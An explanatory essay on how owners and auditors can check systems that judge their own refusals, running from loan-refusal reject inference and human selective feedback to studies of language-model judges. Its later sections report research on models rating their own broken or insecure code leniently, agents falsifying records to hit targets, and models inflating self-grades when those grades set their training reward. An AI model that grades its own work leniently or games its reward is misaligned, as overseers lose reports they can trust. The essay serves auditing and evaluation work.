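The cutoff in the second step can determine the grade. Suppose the lender's model gives every refused applicant the same 20% risk. With a cutoff of 50%, all 4,000 are counted as good borrowers, and the refusals appear to have cost 400,000. With a cutoff at the break-even rate of 10%, all 4,000 are counted as defaulters, and the refusals appear to be worth 3,600,000. Real scores vary, so the difference would usually be smaller. Crook and Banasik made the choice less arbitrary by using cutoffs at which the predicted number of bad borrowers among accepted applicants matched the actual number.

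Other versions rely on different assumptions. In parcelling, the lender sorts the refused applicants into score ranges and gives each range a default rate, which it can set higher than the rate among accepted borrowers with similar scores. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) notes that parcelling can work if the lender gets this adjustment right, but the lender's repayment records don't contain the right value. Re-weighting leaves out the refused applicants and gives more weight to the accepted borrowers who resemble them. If a score range contains 50 accepted and 150 refused applicants, the 50 accepted borrowers represent all 200, so each counts four times. The method assumes that accepted and refused applicants with the same score repay equally often, which can fail if the original decision used information that the new model lacks.

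Crook and Banasik could test these methods because they had data from a lender that had accepted almost everyone who applied for a credit product during part of 1997. The lender had also recorded which applicants it would normally have rejected. About a third of the 12,208 applicants were bad borrowers, meaning the lender passed their accounts to debt recovery within 12 months.

Reject inference had almost no room to improve the model. Crook and Banasik used AUC to measure how well a model ranks applicants. AUC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. A model built only on the applicants the lender would have accepted had an AUC of 0.7818 when tested on all applicants, compared with 0.7837 for a model built on everyone's real outcomes. Re-weighting lowered the accepted-only model's AUC to 0.7765.

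Crook and Banasik tested extrapolation on part of the same data, using artificial acceptance rules of varying strictness. Extrapolation changed the share of correct classifications from 70.20% to 69.80% when the rule accepted only the safest fifth of applicants, and from 72.47% to 72.63% when it accepted four fifths. They concluded that extrapolation was "both useless and harmless". The study later became a journal article (Crook and Banasik, 2004). Banasik repeats the finding that re-weighting (also called augmentation) made predictions worse in *Reject Inference Augmentation and Sample Selection*.

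"Harmless" refers to how well the model classifies applicants, but a self-grade also requires an accurate default rate for the refused. A model can rank people correctly and still put that rate at 20% when it is 8%. In the same experiments, a cutoff based on the true share of bad borrowers among all applicants raised correct classifications from 70.20% to 72.56% when the rule accepted only the safest fifth. Extrapolation is largely an attempt to estimate this share, but its estimate was too inaccurate to help. The lender's "losses prevented" figure depends on the same kind of estimate.

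Testing the model on accepted borrowers doesn't solve the problem. With the strictest rule, the model classified 89.30% of accepted applicants correctly but only 70.20% of all applicants. Crook and Banasik call the gap the "accept analysis delusion". A lender makes this mistake if it cites its model's accuracy on accepted borrowers to support the 20%.

### Newer tests, and a case where filling in worked

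Kozodoi and colleagues used data from Monedo, a lender that issued small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused, so the researchers could check each method against real outcomes. A borrower counted as bad after at least three consecutive months of missed payments. Of the randomly approved borrowers, 66% were bad, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted in the usual way.

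The researchers trained models with several forms of reject inference and tested them on the random sample. The last column below is the share of bad borrowers among the applicants each model would accept, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

| Treatment of refused applicants in training | AUC | Bad borrowers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| All entered as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
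| Entered by score and cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Re-weighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Labeling every refused applicant as bad gave the worst model, even though most of them probably were bad. Kozodoi and colleagues report that Monedo accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If so, the two bad rates imply that roughly 73% to 84% of those refused would not have repaid. The rest were mislabeled, and there were still enough of them to harm the model.

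The best result came from the researchers' own method, bias-aware self-learning. It skips refused applicants who are very unlike the accepted ones, because a model fitted to accepted borrowers is least reliable for them. It also skips those so similar to accepted applicants that they add little. The method then uses a simple model to label some of the rest and trains a more complex model on the enlarged dataset. Most of the gain came from choosing which applicants to leave out.

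Kozodoi and colleagues also found that a lender's own estimates can improve an evaluation. They scored the refused applicants with a model like the one behind the original decisions and drew a good or bad outcome for each applicant according to the score. They then calculated the new model's performance and averaged the results over many draws. Filling in the outcomes this way reduced the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.123, using accepted borrowers alone, to 0.011.

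This is strong evidence against rejecting every imputed outcome, although three of the five authors worked at Monedo at the time and the method was their own. Leaving refused applicants out of an evaluation amounts to assuming they are like the accepted ones. At Monedo they were much riskier, so even rough scores improved the evaluation. For the invented lender, leaving them out is more accurate than using the model's scores, because it amounts to giving them the accepted borrowers' default rate of 5%, which is closer to the true 8% than the model's 20% is.

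To know which of these situations it is in, a lender needs real outcomes for some refused applicants. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that researchers without such outcomes either invent data or hide the outcomes of some accepted borrowers and treat those borrowers as refused. Both approaches test a method on substitute cases, which may differ from the applicants the lender actually refused. In *Reject Inference Fallacies*, Tom (2023) argues that inferring refused applicants' outcomes from a model of accepted borrowers "provides no new information", though he also finds that such a model already extrapolates quite well to refused applicants.

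Statisticians can sometimes correct for missing outcomes by using a characteristic that predicts the outcome but has no separate influence on whether it is observed. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) looked for such a characteristic in two credit-scoring applications and found none that was usable. He argues that this was inevitable because lenders use any characteristic that helps predict default when they decide whom to accept, which disqualifies it.

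Standard performance measures may not reveal the problem. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) tested two machine learning methods on three datasets, comparing lenders that did and didn't approve some applicants they would otherwise have refused. Accuracy was higher when lenders approved none of these applicants, but the quality of the rejections improved when they approved some. An owner who tracks only accuracy would therefore see a reason to stop collecting the outcomes that could expose the system's mistakes.

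### Why people stay confident in their refusals

Loan officers and hiring managers faced the same gap long before software made the decisions. In 1978 the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth asked why people who select others remain confident even when their judgement is poor. Selectors mostly see how the people they accepted turned out, and those people's success rate depends on more than the selector's skill. It will be high if most applicants are good, no matter who chooses. Acceptance can also cause success, for example when a company trains the people it hires.

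The invented lender's officers see 95% of their loans repaid. If 8% of the refused applicants would have defaulted, then 9,380 of all 10,000 applicants would have repaid, and choosing borrowers by lottery would have produced a repayment rate of about 93.8%. An officer could hardly notice a difference of about one loan in a hundred, so everyday experience would feel like proof of good judgement whether or not the officers had much skill.

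People may also fill in the outcomes they never see. Elwin, Juslin, Olsson and colleagues (2007) proposed in *Constructivist Coding* that people remember a case without feedback as if it had ended the way they expected. A loan officer who refuses an applicant as a likely defaulter would later remember that applicant as having defaulted. The lender's file has the same flaw, because the lender filled in the missing outcomes with its own predictions.

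*What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* (2010) tested this idea in three experiments. Participants learned the outcome depending on their own decision in some conditions, as in lending, and depending on the outcome itself in others. Using a model in which people judge a new case by its similarity to remembered cases, the researchers compared different assumptions about what people store when they get no feedback. The results supported the assumption that people store the outcome they consider most likely.

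This habit doesn't necessarily lead to bad decisions. In the 2007 study, people who learned from selective feedback performed no worse for it. One reason could be that filling in bad outcomes corrects a memory that otherwise holds mostly successes. If the lender's officers remembered only their accepted borrowers, they would expect about 5% of all applicants to default and might start accepting the ones they now refuse. If 15% of that group would actually default, accepting all 4,000 would lose 200,000. Officers who remembered every refused applicant as a defaulter would avoid that loss.

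Those officers would make the right decision, but their memory would lead them to value the refusals at 3,600,000, eighteen times the true value of 200,000. The decision is right as long as their estimate falls on the correct side of the 10% break-even rate, but grading the refusals requires the rate itself. If the true rate were 8%, the same memory would keep them making the wrong decision. Evidence that a system decides well is therefore not enough to support the savings it reports.

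People also differ in how they handle missing feedback. In three later experiments, a model based on remembered cases best described many participants, usually a version that filled in missing outcomes. A model that accounts for selective feedback best described nearly as many. An auditor who interviews loan officers about refused applicants should therefore ask which cases they can document, because some officers may be remembering what they expected to happen instead of what happened.

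### Refused options get no second look

A wrong belief can survive years of experience if it determines what the decision-maker sees. *Living and Learning* (2012) tested this with a recruitment task in two experiments. Participants with wrong beliefs about which applicants were suitable chose whom to hire and learned nothing about those they rejected. They hired fewer people when their task was to perform well, and the results seemed to confirm their beliefs. When their task was to learn, they hired more people, saw a more representative sample and corrected their beliefs. Participants who hired fewer applicants also came to believe that fewer were suitable, apparently because they counted the people they rejected as unsuitable.

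Jerker Denrell and James March, who studied how organisations learn, described the general mechanism in 2001. They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. People avoid an option after a bad first experience, so if that experience was misleading, they never find out and continue to underrate the option. They do find out when a good first experience was misleading, because they try the option again. The effect is strongest for risky and unfamiliar options, because their first results are the least reliable guide to later ones.

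The lender could make this mistake with any new group of customers. Suppose that 8% of the people in a certain trade default, so lending to them is profitable. The lender makes 25 trial loans and stops lending to the group if more than 10% default, which means three or more. By chance, this will happen in about 32% of such groups, and their recorded default rates will average about 14%. The recorded outcomes are all real and correct, but they overstate the risk of every group the lender abandoned.

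This bias is one reason to treat old observations of refused groups with caution. If a lender cites real defaults to justify refusing a group, an auditor should ask how many loans it made to the group, when it stopped, and whether it stopped because of bad results. If so, the sample is likely to look worse than the group is.

A similar problem arises in software that improves itself by trial and error. *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026), which concerns a system that revises its own tools for understanding video, gives a formula for the chance that the system permanently drops a useful change after one bad trial:

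*P*(lost) = Φ((*ω* − Δ)/*σ*) × (1 − *ρ*)

Δ is the change's true advantage over the current version, *σ* is the size of the random error in a trial, and *ρ* is the chance that the system reconsiders a change it has dropped. *ω* is the amount by which the current version's score is too high, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the true advantage is half of *σ*, the current score is accurate and the system never reconsiders dropped changes, the system loses the change 31% of the time. If the current score is also too high by half of *σ*, the loss rate rises to 50%. Reconsidering a fifth of dropped changes lowers that rate to 40%.

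This model has little experimental support. In one group of 12 runs, six never adopted a larger retrieval budget. That fits the predicted rejection rate of 58.5%, but 12 runs are too few to show whether an inflated current score contributed. The formula is still useful to an auditor because the owner controls *ρ*. If a system never reconsiders its refusals, *ρ* is zero, and the owner can raise it by accepting a random share of refused cases.

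### Outcomes from the owner's simulator

Some owners fill in the missing outcome with a simulation. They still supply the outcome and the assumptions behind it, although a simulation can look more objective than a scoring model's estimate.

Google supplied the missing outcomes itself when it reported on its self-driving cars. California requires companies that test such cars to report "disengagements", in which the safety driver takes control because of a technology failure or another concern. By taking over, the driver refuses to let the car continue, so nobody sees what it would have done. For its December 2015 report to the state's vehicle regulator, Google used its own simulator to judge which takeovers had prevented a collision. 9to5Google's *Google self-driving cars would have caused 10 accidents in 2015* reported the results to the public as crashes that only the safety drivers had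 averted. The article also mentions 17 accidents that the cars were actually involved in over more than 1.3 million miles of autonomous driving. Other people were present at those accidents and could dispute Google's account of them, but the 10 averted crashes came only from Google's simulator.

Google's incentive was the opposite of the lender's. In Google's case a human refused and the car was under scrutiny, so the company would look better if its simulations showed that few takeovers had been necessary. An auditor can use this incentive to decide which assumptions to question first, though it doesn't mean that Google biased the result.

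A simulator can start from the recorded positions and speeds of everything near the car, and the company can run the same driving software that was in control, so it has far more information than a lender has about a loan it never made. The weak point is the simulator's assumptions about how other people would have reacted. At 50 km/h a car travels about seven metres in half a second, so if the simulated driver of another car brakes half a second earlier, a collision can become a near miss. An auditor should ask who set the reaction times, whether the verdicts change when those times vary within a realistic range, and how often the simulator reproduces the known outcomes of real incidents.

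California has since begun to move away from reports of takeovers. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (February 2026) that the disengagement reports it still published were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". It proposed to replace them with counts of other events, including system failures, immobilised vehicles, traffic violations and hard braking. The proposal defines hard braking as a slowdown of at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a public road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

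The California DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Companies will have to report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled, according to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some rules took effect immediately, and the DMV is phasing in others. The new measures cover what actually happened, so companies can report them without simulating an outcome. But Google's original question remains open, because a regulator can't tell from a count of hard braking whether a driver who took over early and steered gently around a cyclist prevented a crash.

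## Testing AI models that judge their own decisions

An owner with neither outcomes nor a simulator can ask a language model whether each decision was right. Suppose the invented lender lets a language model decide on applications, then has the same model reread the refused files and judge which refusals were justified. These judgments may be mistaken for a second opinion, even though they come from the model that made the decisions. An auditor can start measuring how lenient such a model is toward its own work before anyone knows how the refused applicants would have repaid.

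### Changing only the apparent author

A model may grade its own work higher than other work because its own is better, so comparing those grades isn't enough to show self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which examines models that rank answers to medical questions, instead compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the ranks several outside judges give that same answer. Because the answer is the same, its quality can't explain a difference between the ranks, and a remaining difference points to self-preference. Ranking also prevents a generally lenient judge from putting every answer first. The study also reports how often each model picks its own answer as the winner, but that figure reflects both the quality of the answer and the behavior of the judge.

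A stricter test also keeps the judge the same. The auditor has one model grade the same item twice with the same rubric, presenting the item once as the model's own work and once as someone else's. If the grade changes consistently, the apparent author must be the reason. To find out which grade is right, the auditor still needs ground truth, such as whether code passes a software test, or at least the grades of other judges.

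Where ground truth exists, researchers often report AUROC, which the credit-scoring studies call AUC. Here it is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen correct item above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Adding two points to every grade doesn't change the AUROC, because the items stay in the same order, so an auditor also needs the average grades.

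### Grades for code the model has just written

In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues ran the stricter test on ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using three formats. In the baseline, the user presents the item in a new conversation. In the "previous turn" format, the item appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model produces the item and rates it within one reply.

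The main tasks involved code and computer use. In one, the models wrote fixes for real software bugs and rated how correct the fixes were. Each bug came with tests that showed whether the fix worked. In another, the models wrote insecure code because of comments planted in the source files, then rated its risk and said whether they would approve it. The researchers also had models rate the risk of actions such as opening a suspicious email or sending confidential documents to an outsider. Smaller experiments covered essays and multiple-choice questions.

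For the correctness of code, the study gives these AUROC figures:

| Format | The judge's own code | Another model's code |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 | not given |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |

At an AUROC of 0.99, the judge rates a broken fix above a working one in about 1 of every 100 random pairs, compared with about 11 at 0.89. The ranking got worse because the ratings of broken code rose more than those of working code. If all ratings had risen equally, the AUROC would have stayed at 0.99.

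It is not entirely clear whose ratings these are. According to the text, Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, but according to the chart's caption, GPT-5 wrote the code and both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 rated it. If the caption is right, the two columns compare different judges. The drop from 0.99 to 0.89 within the first column is safer evidence because only the format changes there.

Other tasks produced larger errors. In one setting, a judge was five times as likely to approve insecure code when the format presented the code as the judge's own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Reasoning more before giving a rating did not consistently improve the results. Every model showed the bias on some tasks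 but not all. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and the prompts were simpler than a long working session, so the size of the effect may differ in current systems.

### Why a test on other models' work misses the problem

Developers usually test a judge on a fixed collection of items with known answers, written by people or by other models. They can also insert those items into the conversation as if the judge had produced them. In the code experiment, a judge tested this way still scored 0.99, so it would have passed. It made errors when it judged code it had actually written. A developer who relied on the fixed collection would overestimate the judge and might also choose the wrong approval threshold. If broken code by other models rarely gets more than 6 out of 10, then 7 looks like a safe cutoff, but the judge may give its own broken code an 8.

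The lender could make the same mistake by testing its reviewer on the loan officers' old refusals. Good results on those wouldn't show how the reviewer treats refusals it has just made. The test has to include the system's own recent decisions, in the format it uses every day.

Testing a model on work it didn't produce can sometimes reveal bias in how it judges its own actions. In 200 prepared computer-use scenarios, none of the actions came from the model under test, yet its ratings still shifted when the format presented them as its own. However, finding no bias in such a test doesn't establish that the model judges its own work fairly.

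The obvious fix is to copy the decision and the relevant file into a new conversation before asking for a grade. This takes more computing time because the model has to read the material again, which is one reason developers may prefer a follow-up question.

### Labels, recognition and decisions left in view

Khullar and colleagues found that telling the judge who made a decision mattered much less than leaving the decision in the conversation. When they said in a new conversation that either the judge or another model had written some insecure code, each judge's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale.

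Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that labels saying who made a selection change how models grade it. They had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, so that writing style could not reveal which model had made a selection. The models then graded the selections for qualities such as originality and coherence. A selection's true source barely affected its score, but it scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when the prompt credited another language model.

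The two results are similar relative to their scales. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7, and half a point is 5% of the range from 0 to 10. When Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with research proposals, the overall grade rose by only 0.196 on a scale from 1 to 10, or about 2% of the range, and the grade for feasibility fell. Labels seem to have a small effect that varies with the question. An auditor gains nothing from including them, so it makes sense to leave them out.

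A judge can still recognise its own output after the author label is removed. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges which outputs they had written. Self-preference was clearly stronger for the outputs that a judge recognised, especially on a coding test. These judges had detailed rubrics, so strict grading instructions alone don't eliminate self-preference.

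Seeing an earlier decision can also influence a model's later one. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model. The researchers asked it which of two latitudes belonged to a city, showed it advice that supposedly came from another model, and let it answer again. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when the researchers had hidden that answer. When it could see its first answer and received no advice, it never changed its answer.

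Some of the changes in the hidden condition were random variation between runs, so 32.5% isn't the rate at which the model corrected mistakes. The result still suggests a better way to review refusals. The lender can give the reviewer the application and the lending criteria without the decision and ask whether to accept, rather than asking whether the refusal was justified. Challenging the refusal would work less well, because the models in this study gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them.

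*Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) includes a prompt that names the chosen option and then tells the model not to let the choice influence its assessment. An auditor can't easily verify that a model followed such an instruction, but checking that a prompt omits the decision is much easier.

### Separating self-leniency from general leniency

A reviewer that approves most of its own refusals may be favoring itself, or it may approve most refusals by anybody. To tell these apart, the auditor needs another judge and another set of decisions. Suppose the lender's model and an outside model each review 200 of the model's refusals and 200 older refusals by loan officers. These are the shares they call justified:

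| Reviewer | The model's refusals | The officers' refusals |
|---|---|---|
| The lender's model | 85% | 80% |
| The outside model | 75% | 74% |
| Difference | 10 points | 6 points |

The lender's model is 10 points more generous than the outside model about its own refusals. It is also 6 points more generous about the officers' refusals, where it has no work of its own to defend. That leaves 4 points of self-leniency:

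self-leniency = (85 − 75) − (80 − 74) = 4

A 4-point effect is eight files out of 200. If the four percentages were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 11 points either way. Having both models review the same files should narrow that margin, but the lender would still need many more files to be confident of a 4-point effect.

*DistressBench* (2026), a test of how well models support people in crisis, applies this idea to three judges and 25 models. It estimates how lenient each judge is overall and how good each model's answers are, then checks whether judges give models from their own family higher grades than these estimates predict. Llama 4 Maverick's grades were 0.075 higher than average overall, but its grade for its own family was 0.009 lower than predicted. Simply comparing its grades for its own family with the other judges' grades would have made its general leniency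 look like bias.

Differences in quality can also look like self-preference. In the blind part of the story experiment by Chae and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections an average of 4.88 and other models' selections 3.79, but nearly every other judge also liked Kimi's selections. After the researchers controlled for quality and each judge's severity, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same grade, the average self-preference fell to 0.003 points. With those two judges included, it was 0.18, although an analysis that let the bias differ between judges found no significant effect.

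Uncertainty is another possible explanation. A judge that can't solve a hard problem may prefer a wrong answer because it can't see the error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares how often a judge favors its own wrong answer with how often it favors one from a similarly capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference. According to Chae and colleagues, uncertainty explains almost 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported. An auditor can make the same comparison for false refusals by giving the judge some of its own and some from a comparable system.

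### Four judges of rule-breaking

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) provides real numbers for the subtraction. It tested 12 models on 40 tasks, each in two versions. The tasks set a performance target that tempted the agent to break a rule, for example by falsifying patient records to fill a clinical trial. Four of the models also served as judges and scored each run from 0 to 5, with 3 or more meaning intentional misconduct. The table compares the misconduct rate each judge found with the rate based on the median of the other three, so a negative gap means that the judge was more lenient.

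| Judge | Its rate for its own runs | The other judges' rate | Gap on its own runs | Gap on other models' runs | Difference between the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 59.0% | 62.8% | −3.8 | +3.6 | −7.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.8% | 21.2% | −2.5 | +4.0 | −6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% | 43.8% | −5.0 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

Gemini had the largest gap on its own runs, but part of that gap came from its general leniency. Grok and GPT-5.5 were stricter than the other judges toward other models and more lenient toward themselves, so general leniency can't explain their results.

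These effects are small. With about 80 runs per model, the gaps on the judges' own runs come from a net difference of three runs for Grok, two for GPT-5.5 and four for Gemini. Li and colleagues didn't test the last column for statistical significance, and no human checked the judges' scores.

Claude showed no self-leniency, but the other judges found no misconduct in its 80 runs, so it had nothing to be lenient about. Its +1.5 comes entirely from its ratings of other models and isn't evidence that it judges itself harshly. A fair test would need runs in which Claude had broken the rules.

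To keep self-leniency out of the main results, Li and colleagues excluded each judge's ratings of its own runs. Including them would have changed the verdict in six of 318 cases, always from misconduct to safe. The researchers took this as confirmation of self-preference, but their handling of ties also favors changes to safe. With four judges, the median is the average of the two middle scores, so scores of 0, 0, 3 and 3 give 1.5, which counts as safe. A judge that was too harsh on itself could therefore rarely have changed a verdict.

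The judges also received each run in a separate prompt, as the history of "an AI agent". Khullar and colleagues found judges to be most reliable in a similar format, a new conversation, so the small gaps here don't contradict the larger ones in their study. Models could often recognise their own misconduct. The 11 models that misbehaved each condemned between 61% and 96% of their own bad runs.

Self-grades can also be lower than other models' grades and more accurate. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) had models assess the risk of doing business with particular merchants, a task close to lending, and then grade their own and one another's assessments. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet graded their own work lower than the other models did, and those lower grades were closer to the judgements of 26 human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 graded their own work too high, whether compared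 with the other models' grades or the experts' judgements. A panel of models is a useful comparison, but its members can make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove that a grade is right.

### When the self-grade becomes the reward

None of these experiments rewarded the judge for a good grade, but training can add such a reward. In one version of Africa and Ting's experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two small models that are now old, the model's grade of itself was its training reward. The UK AI Security Institute, which lists the study among its research, calls it "wireheading" when an agent manipulates the measurement of its performance instead of doing the task.

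This happens because a model can get more reward by inflating its grade than by working honestly. Suppose that honest work earns at most *r* per round, where *r* is below 1, and that the model can always award itself 1. Inflating the grade then increases its reward in the current round by at least 1 − *r*. It doesn't reduce later rewards, because the model can award itself 1 again in every future round. On a task where honest grades average 0.20, the advantage averages 0.80 per round, while on a task the model has nearly mastered, it is close to zero.

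On news summaries, self-grades exceeded measured accuracy by about 0.55, and the self-set reward raised that gap to about 0.92. The summaries were also worse. Llama scored about 0.05 with the self-set reward, compared with about 0.20 in a control group that gave no self-grades and was rewarded according to the outside score. On film reviews, the gap with the self-set reward was about 0.20.

The 0.92 is hard to interpret by itself because the outside score for summaries is crude. But the same outside score applied whether or not the self-grade set the reward, so the difference of 0.37 is better evidence that the reward caused grade inflation.

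A model can do a task well and still grade itself too highly, as Mistral did when it reached an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic. The answer and the grade were separate outputs, so training could raise both accuracy and grades. Africa and Ting suggest that more capable models might inflate their grades even without being directly rewarded for it, if they can tell that the grades affect whether people deploy them, but their experiments don't test this.

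If the lender retrains its default model to increase the reported net value of its refusals, that value can rise just because the model predicts more defaults among people who never got a loan. Those people have no repayment records that could show the predictions were wrong. An auditor should ask whether any self-grade affects training, including indirectly, for instance when staff keep the version of the model with the best self-grade.

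### Systems that rewrite their own metrics

Some researchers let the grader change on purpose. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) explains why: an agent that improves itself against a fixed test can't get past that test's limits. The technical paper, *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), describes agents and evaluators that evolve together. *DUET* (2026) leaves the underlying models unchanged and alternately improves the instructions for the agent that does the work and for the agent that grades it.

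*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests what keeps such a metric reliable. The system builds a metric from small programs that each detect one kind of flaw, tunes it to agree with ten reference items of known quality, then checks it against further items not used in tuning. Across three tasks (writing code, querying company databases and writing reports), agents that used this metric to improve achieved 88% to 110% of the gain they achieved with true answers or the best available rubric.

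When Zhang and colleagues removed the protections based on the reference items, the metric stopped detecting anything useful. Even with the protections in place, agents in the report-writing task learned to exploit the rubric. An independent judge caught this, and the researchers repaired the metric by adding one detector. Ten reference items were enough to guide the metric, but outside checks were still necessary.

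An owner who changes graders can compare scores from before and after the change by grading both sets of decisions with both graders. Suppose the lender's first grader gave last year's refusals 70 out of 100, and its new grader gives this year's refusals 82. If the new grader gives last year's refusals 80, then 10 of the 12 points come from the change of grader and 2 from better refusals. The auditor can run this check without any new outcomes if the owner has kept the old grader and the old files.

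### Most studies grade actions, not refusals

The experiments on self-leniency mostly concern actions a model took, such as writing code, sending an email or falsifying a record. Researchers can run the code or inspect the record, but a refusal leaves nothing comparable to test. Researchers don't appear to have tested directly whether language models are right when they say their own refusals were justified.

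Some of the studies exclude refusals or treat them as successes. In one of their computer-use tests, Khullar and colleagues left out cases where a model substituted a safer action or rejected the premise that it had taken a harmful one. Li and colleagues score a refusal on safety or ethical grounds as 0, the best possible score. An agent that refused all 80 tasks on those grounds would have a perfect record, which is reasonable when testing for misconduct but not when grading refusals.

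*RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether models decline to answer when the documents they receive are ambiguous or lack the necessary information. Models wrote the test cases and checked whether their own and other models' cases were valid. GPT-4o passed 100% of its own cases, while other models passed 91.91% of them. Claude 4 Sonnet passed 87.99% of its own cases, while other models passed 96.73% of them. On a second set of cases, the gaps widened in the same directions, to 20.0 points for GPT-4o and 26.3 for Claude. The models were judging test cases, not their own refusals, and the gaps could reflect how readily each model passes any case rather than how it treats its own.

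*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) found that some open models mislabel whether they refused a request at all. An owner who asks a model to count its refusals before grading them may therefore start with the wrong cases.

The results for code may not carry over to refusals. A model may defend a refusal because the refusal is already in the conversation, as Gemma did with its answers about latitudes. But a model trained to be helpful may be quick to call its own refusals excessive, so the auditor has to measure the direction of the bias as well as its size.

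To test a model that reviews its own refusals, the auditor needs refusals that the system actually made, including some known to be wrong. The model should review each case once in the original conversation and once in a new one that omits the decision. Suppose that 100 of 200 refusals were justified, and the model approves 150 in the original conversations and 120 in the new ones. The owner would report that 75% were justified based on the first review and 60% based on the second, when the true figure is 50%. Moving the review to a new conversation would therefore remove 15 of the 25 excess percentage points. The auditor should also check which refusals the model approves, because it could approve exactly 100 and still include some that were wrong.

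A lender can check whether its refusals were right by lending to some of the applicants it would normally refuse. For an AI assistant, the right answers would have to come largely from human raters.

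## Releasing a random sample of refused cases

The most direct way for a lender to learn whether refused applicants would have repaid is to lend to some of them. In a *random release*, the system accepts a randomly chosen share of the cases it would otherwise refuse, and its owner records the outcomes. A case's *propensity* is the known probability that the system accepts it. For the invented lender, the propensity is 1 for an applicant who passes the model and might be 0.02 for one who fails it.

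The choice has to be random. If loan officers pick the refused applicants who look most promising, the released group will probably repay more often than the others would have, and the lender will have selective labels again.

### Weighting outcomes by propensity

Suppose half of the 4,000 refused applicants narrowly missed the lender's cutoff, and the other half missed it by a lot. Their true default rates are 6% and 10%, which average to the 8% used so far. The lender releases 10% of the first group and 2% of the second, and the defaults match the true rates exactly:

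| Group | Refused by the model | Propensity | Released | Defaults | Weight | Weighted defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow misses | 2,000 | 0.10 | 200 | 12 | 10 | 120 |
| Clear misses | 2,000 | 0.02 | 40 | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| All | 4,000 | | 240 | 16 | | 320 |

The raw default rate is 16 out of 240, or 6.7%. This is too low because the lender released more of the safer group. Weighting each outcome by one over its propensity corrects for that: the 320 weighted defaults are 8% of 4,000. This is the inverse-propensity estimator:

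*p̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *A*ᵢ*Y*ᵢ/*e*ᵢ

Here *n* is the number of cases the model would refuse, and *e*ᵢ is the propensity of case *i*. *A*ᵢ is 1 if the lender released the case and 0 if it didn't, and *Y*ᵢ is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. Cases the lender didn't release add zero to the sum, so their missing outcomes don't matter. The estimator works because each case has a chance *e*ᵢ of entering the sum and counts 1/*e*ᵢ times if it does, so on average it counts once.

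The doubly robust estimator also uses the lender's own predictions:

*p̂* = (1/*n*) Σ [*m*ᵢ + (*A*ᵢ/*e*ᵢ)(*Y*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)]

Here *m*ᵢ is the model's predicted probability that applicant *i* defaults. The formula corrects the average prediction using the model's errors on released cases. If the model predicts 20% for everyone, the lender expects 40 defaults among the 200 narrow misses but sees 12, and expects 8 among the 40 clear misses but sees 4. Applying the weights of 10 and 50 gives 28 × 10 + 4 × 50 = 480 too many predicted defaults, or 12 percentage points, so the estimate drops from 20% to 8%.

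Good predictions make the estimate less sensitive to luck. If the draw had released 50 clear misses instead of 40, and five of the 50 had defaulted, the first formula would give 9.25% even though neither group's default rate had changed. The doubly robust formula would give 8.25% with a prediction of 8% for everyone, but 6.75% with the lender's prediction of 20%.

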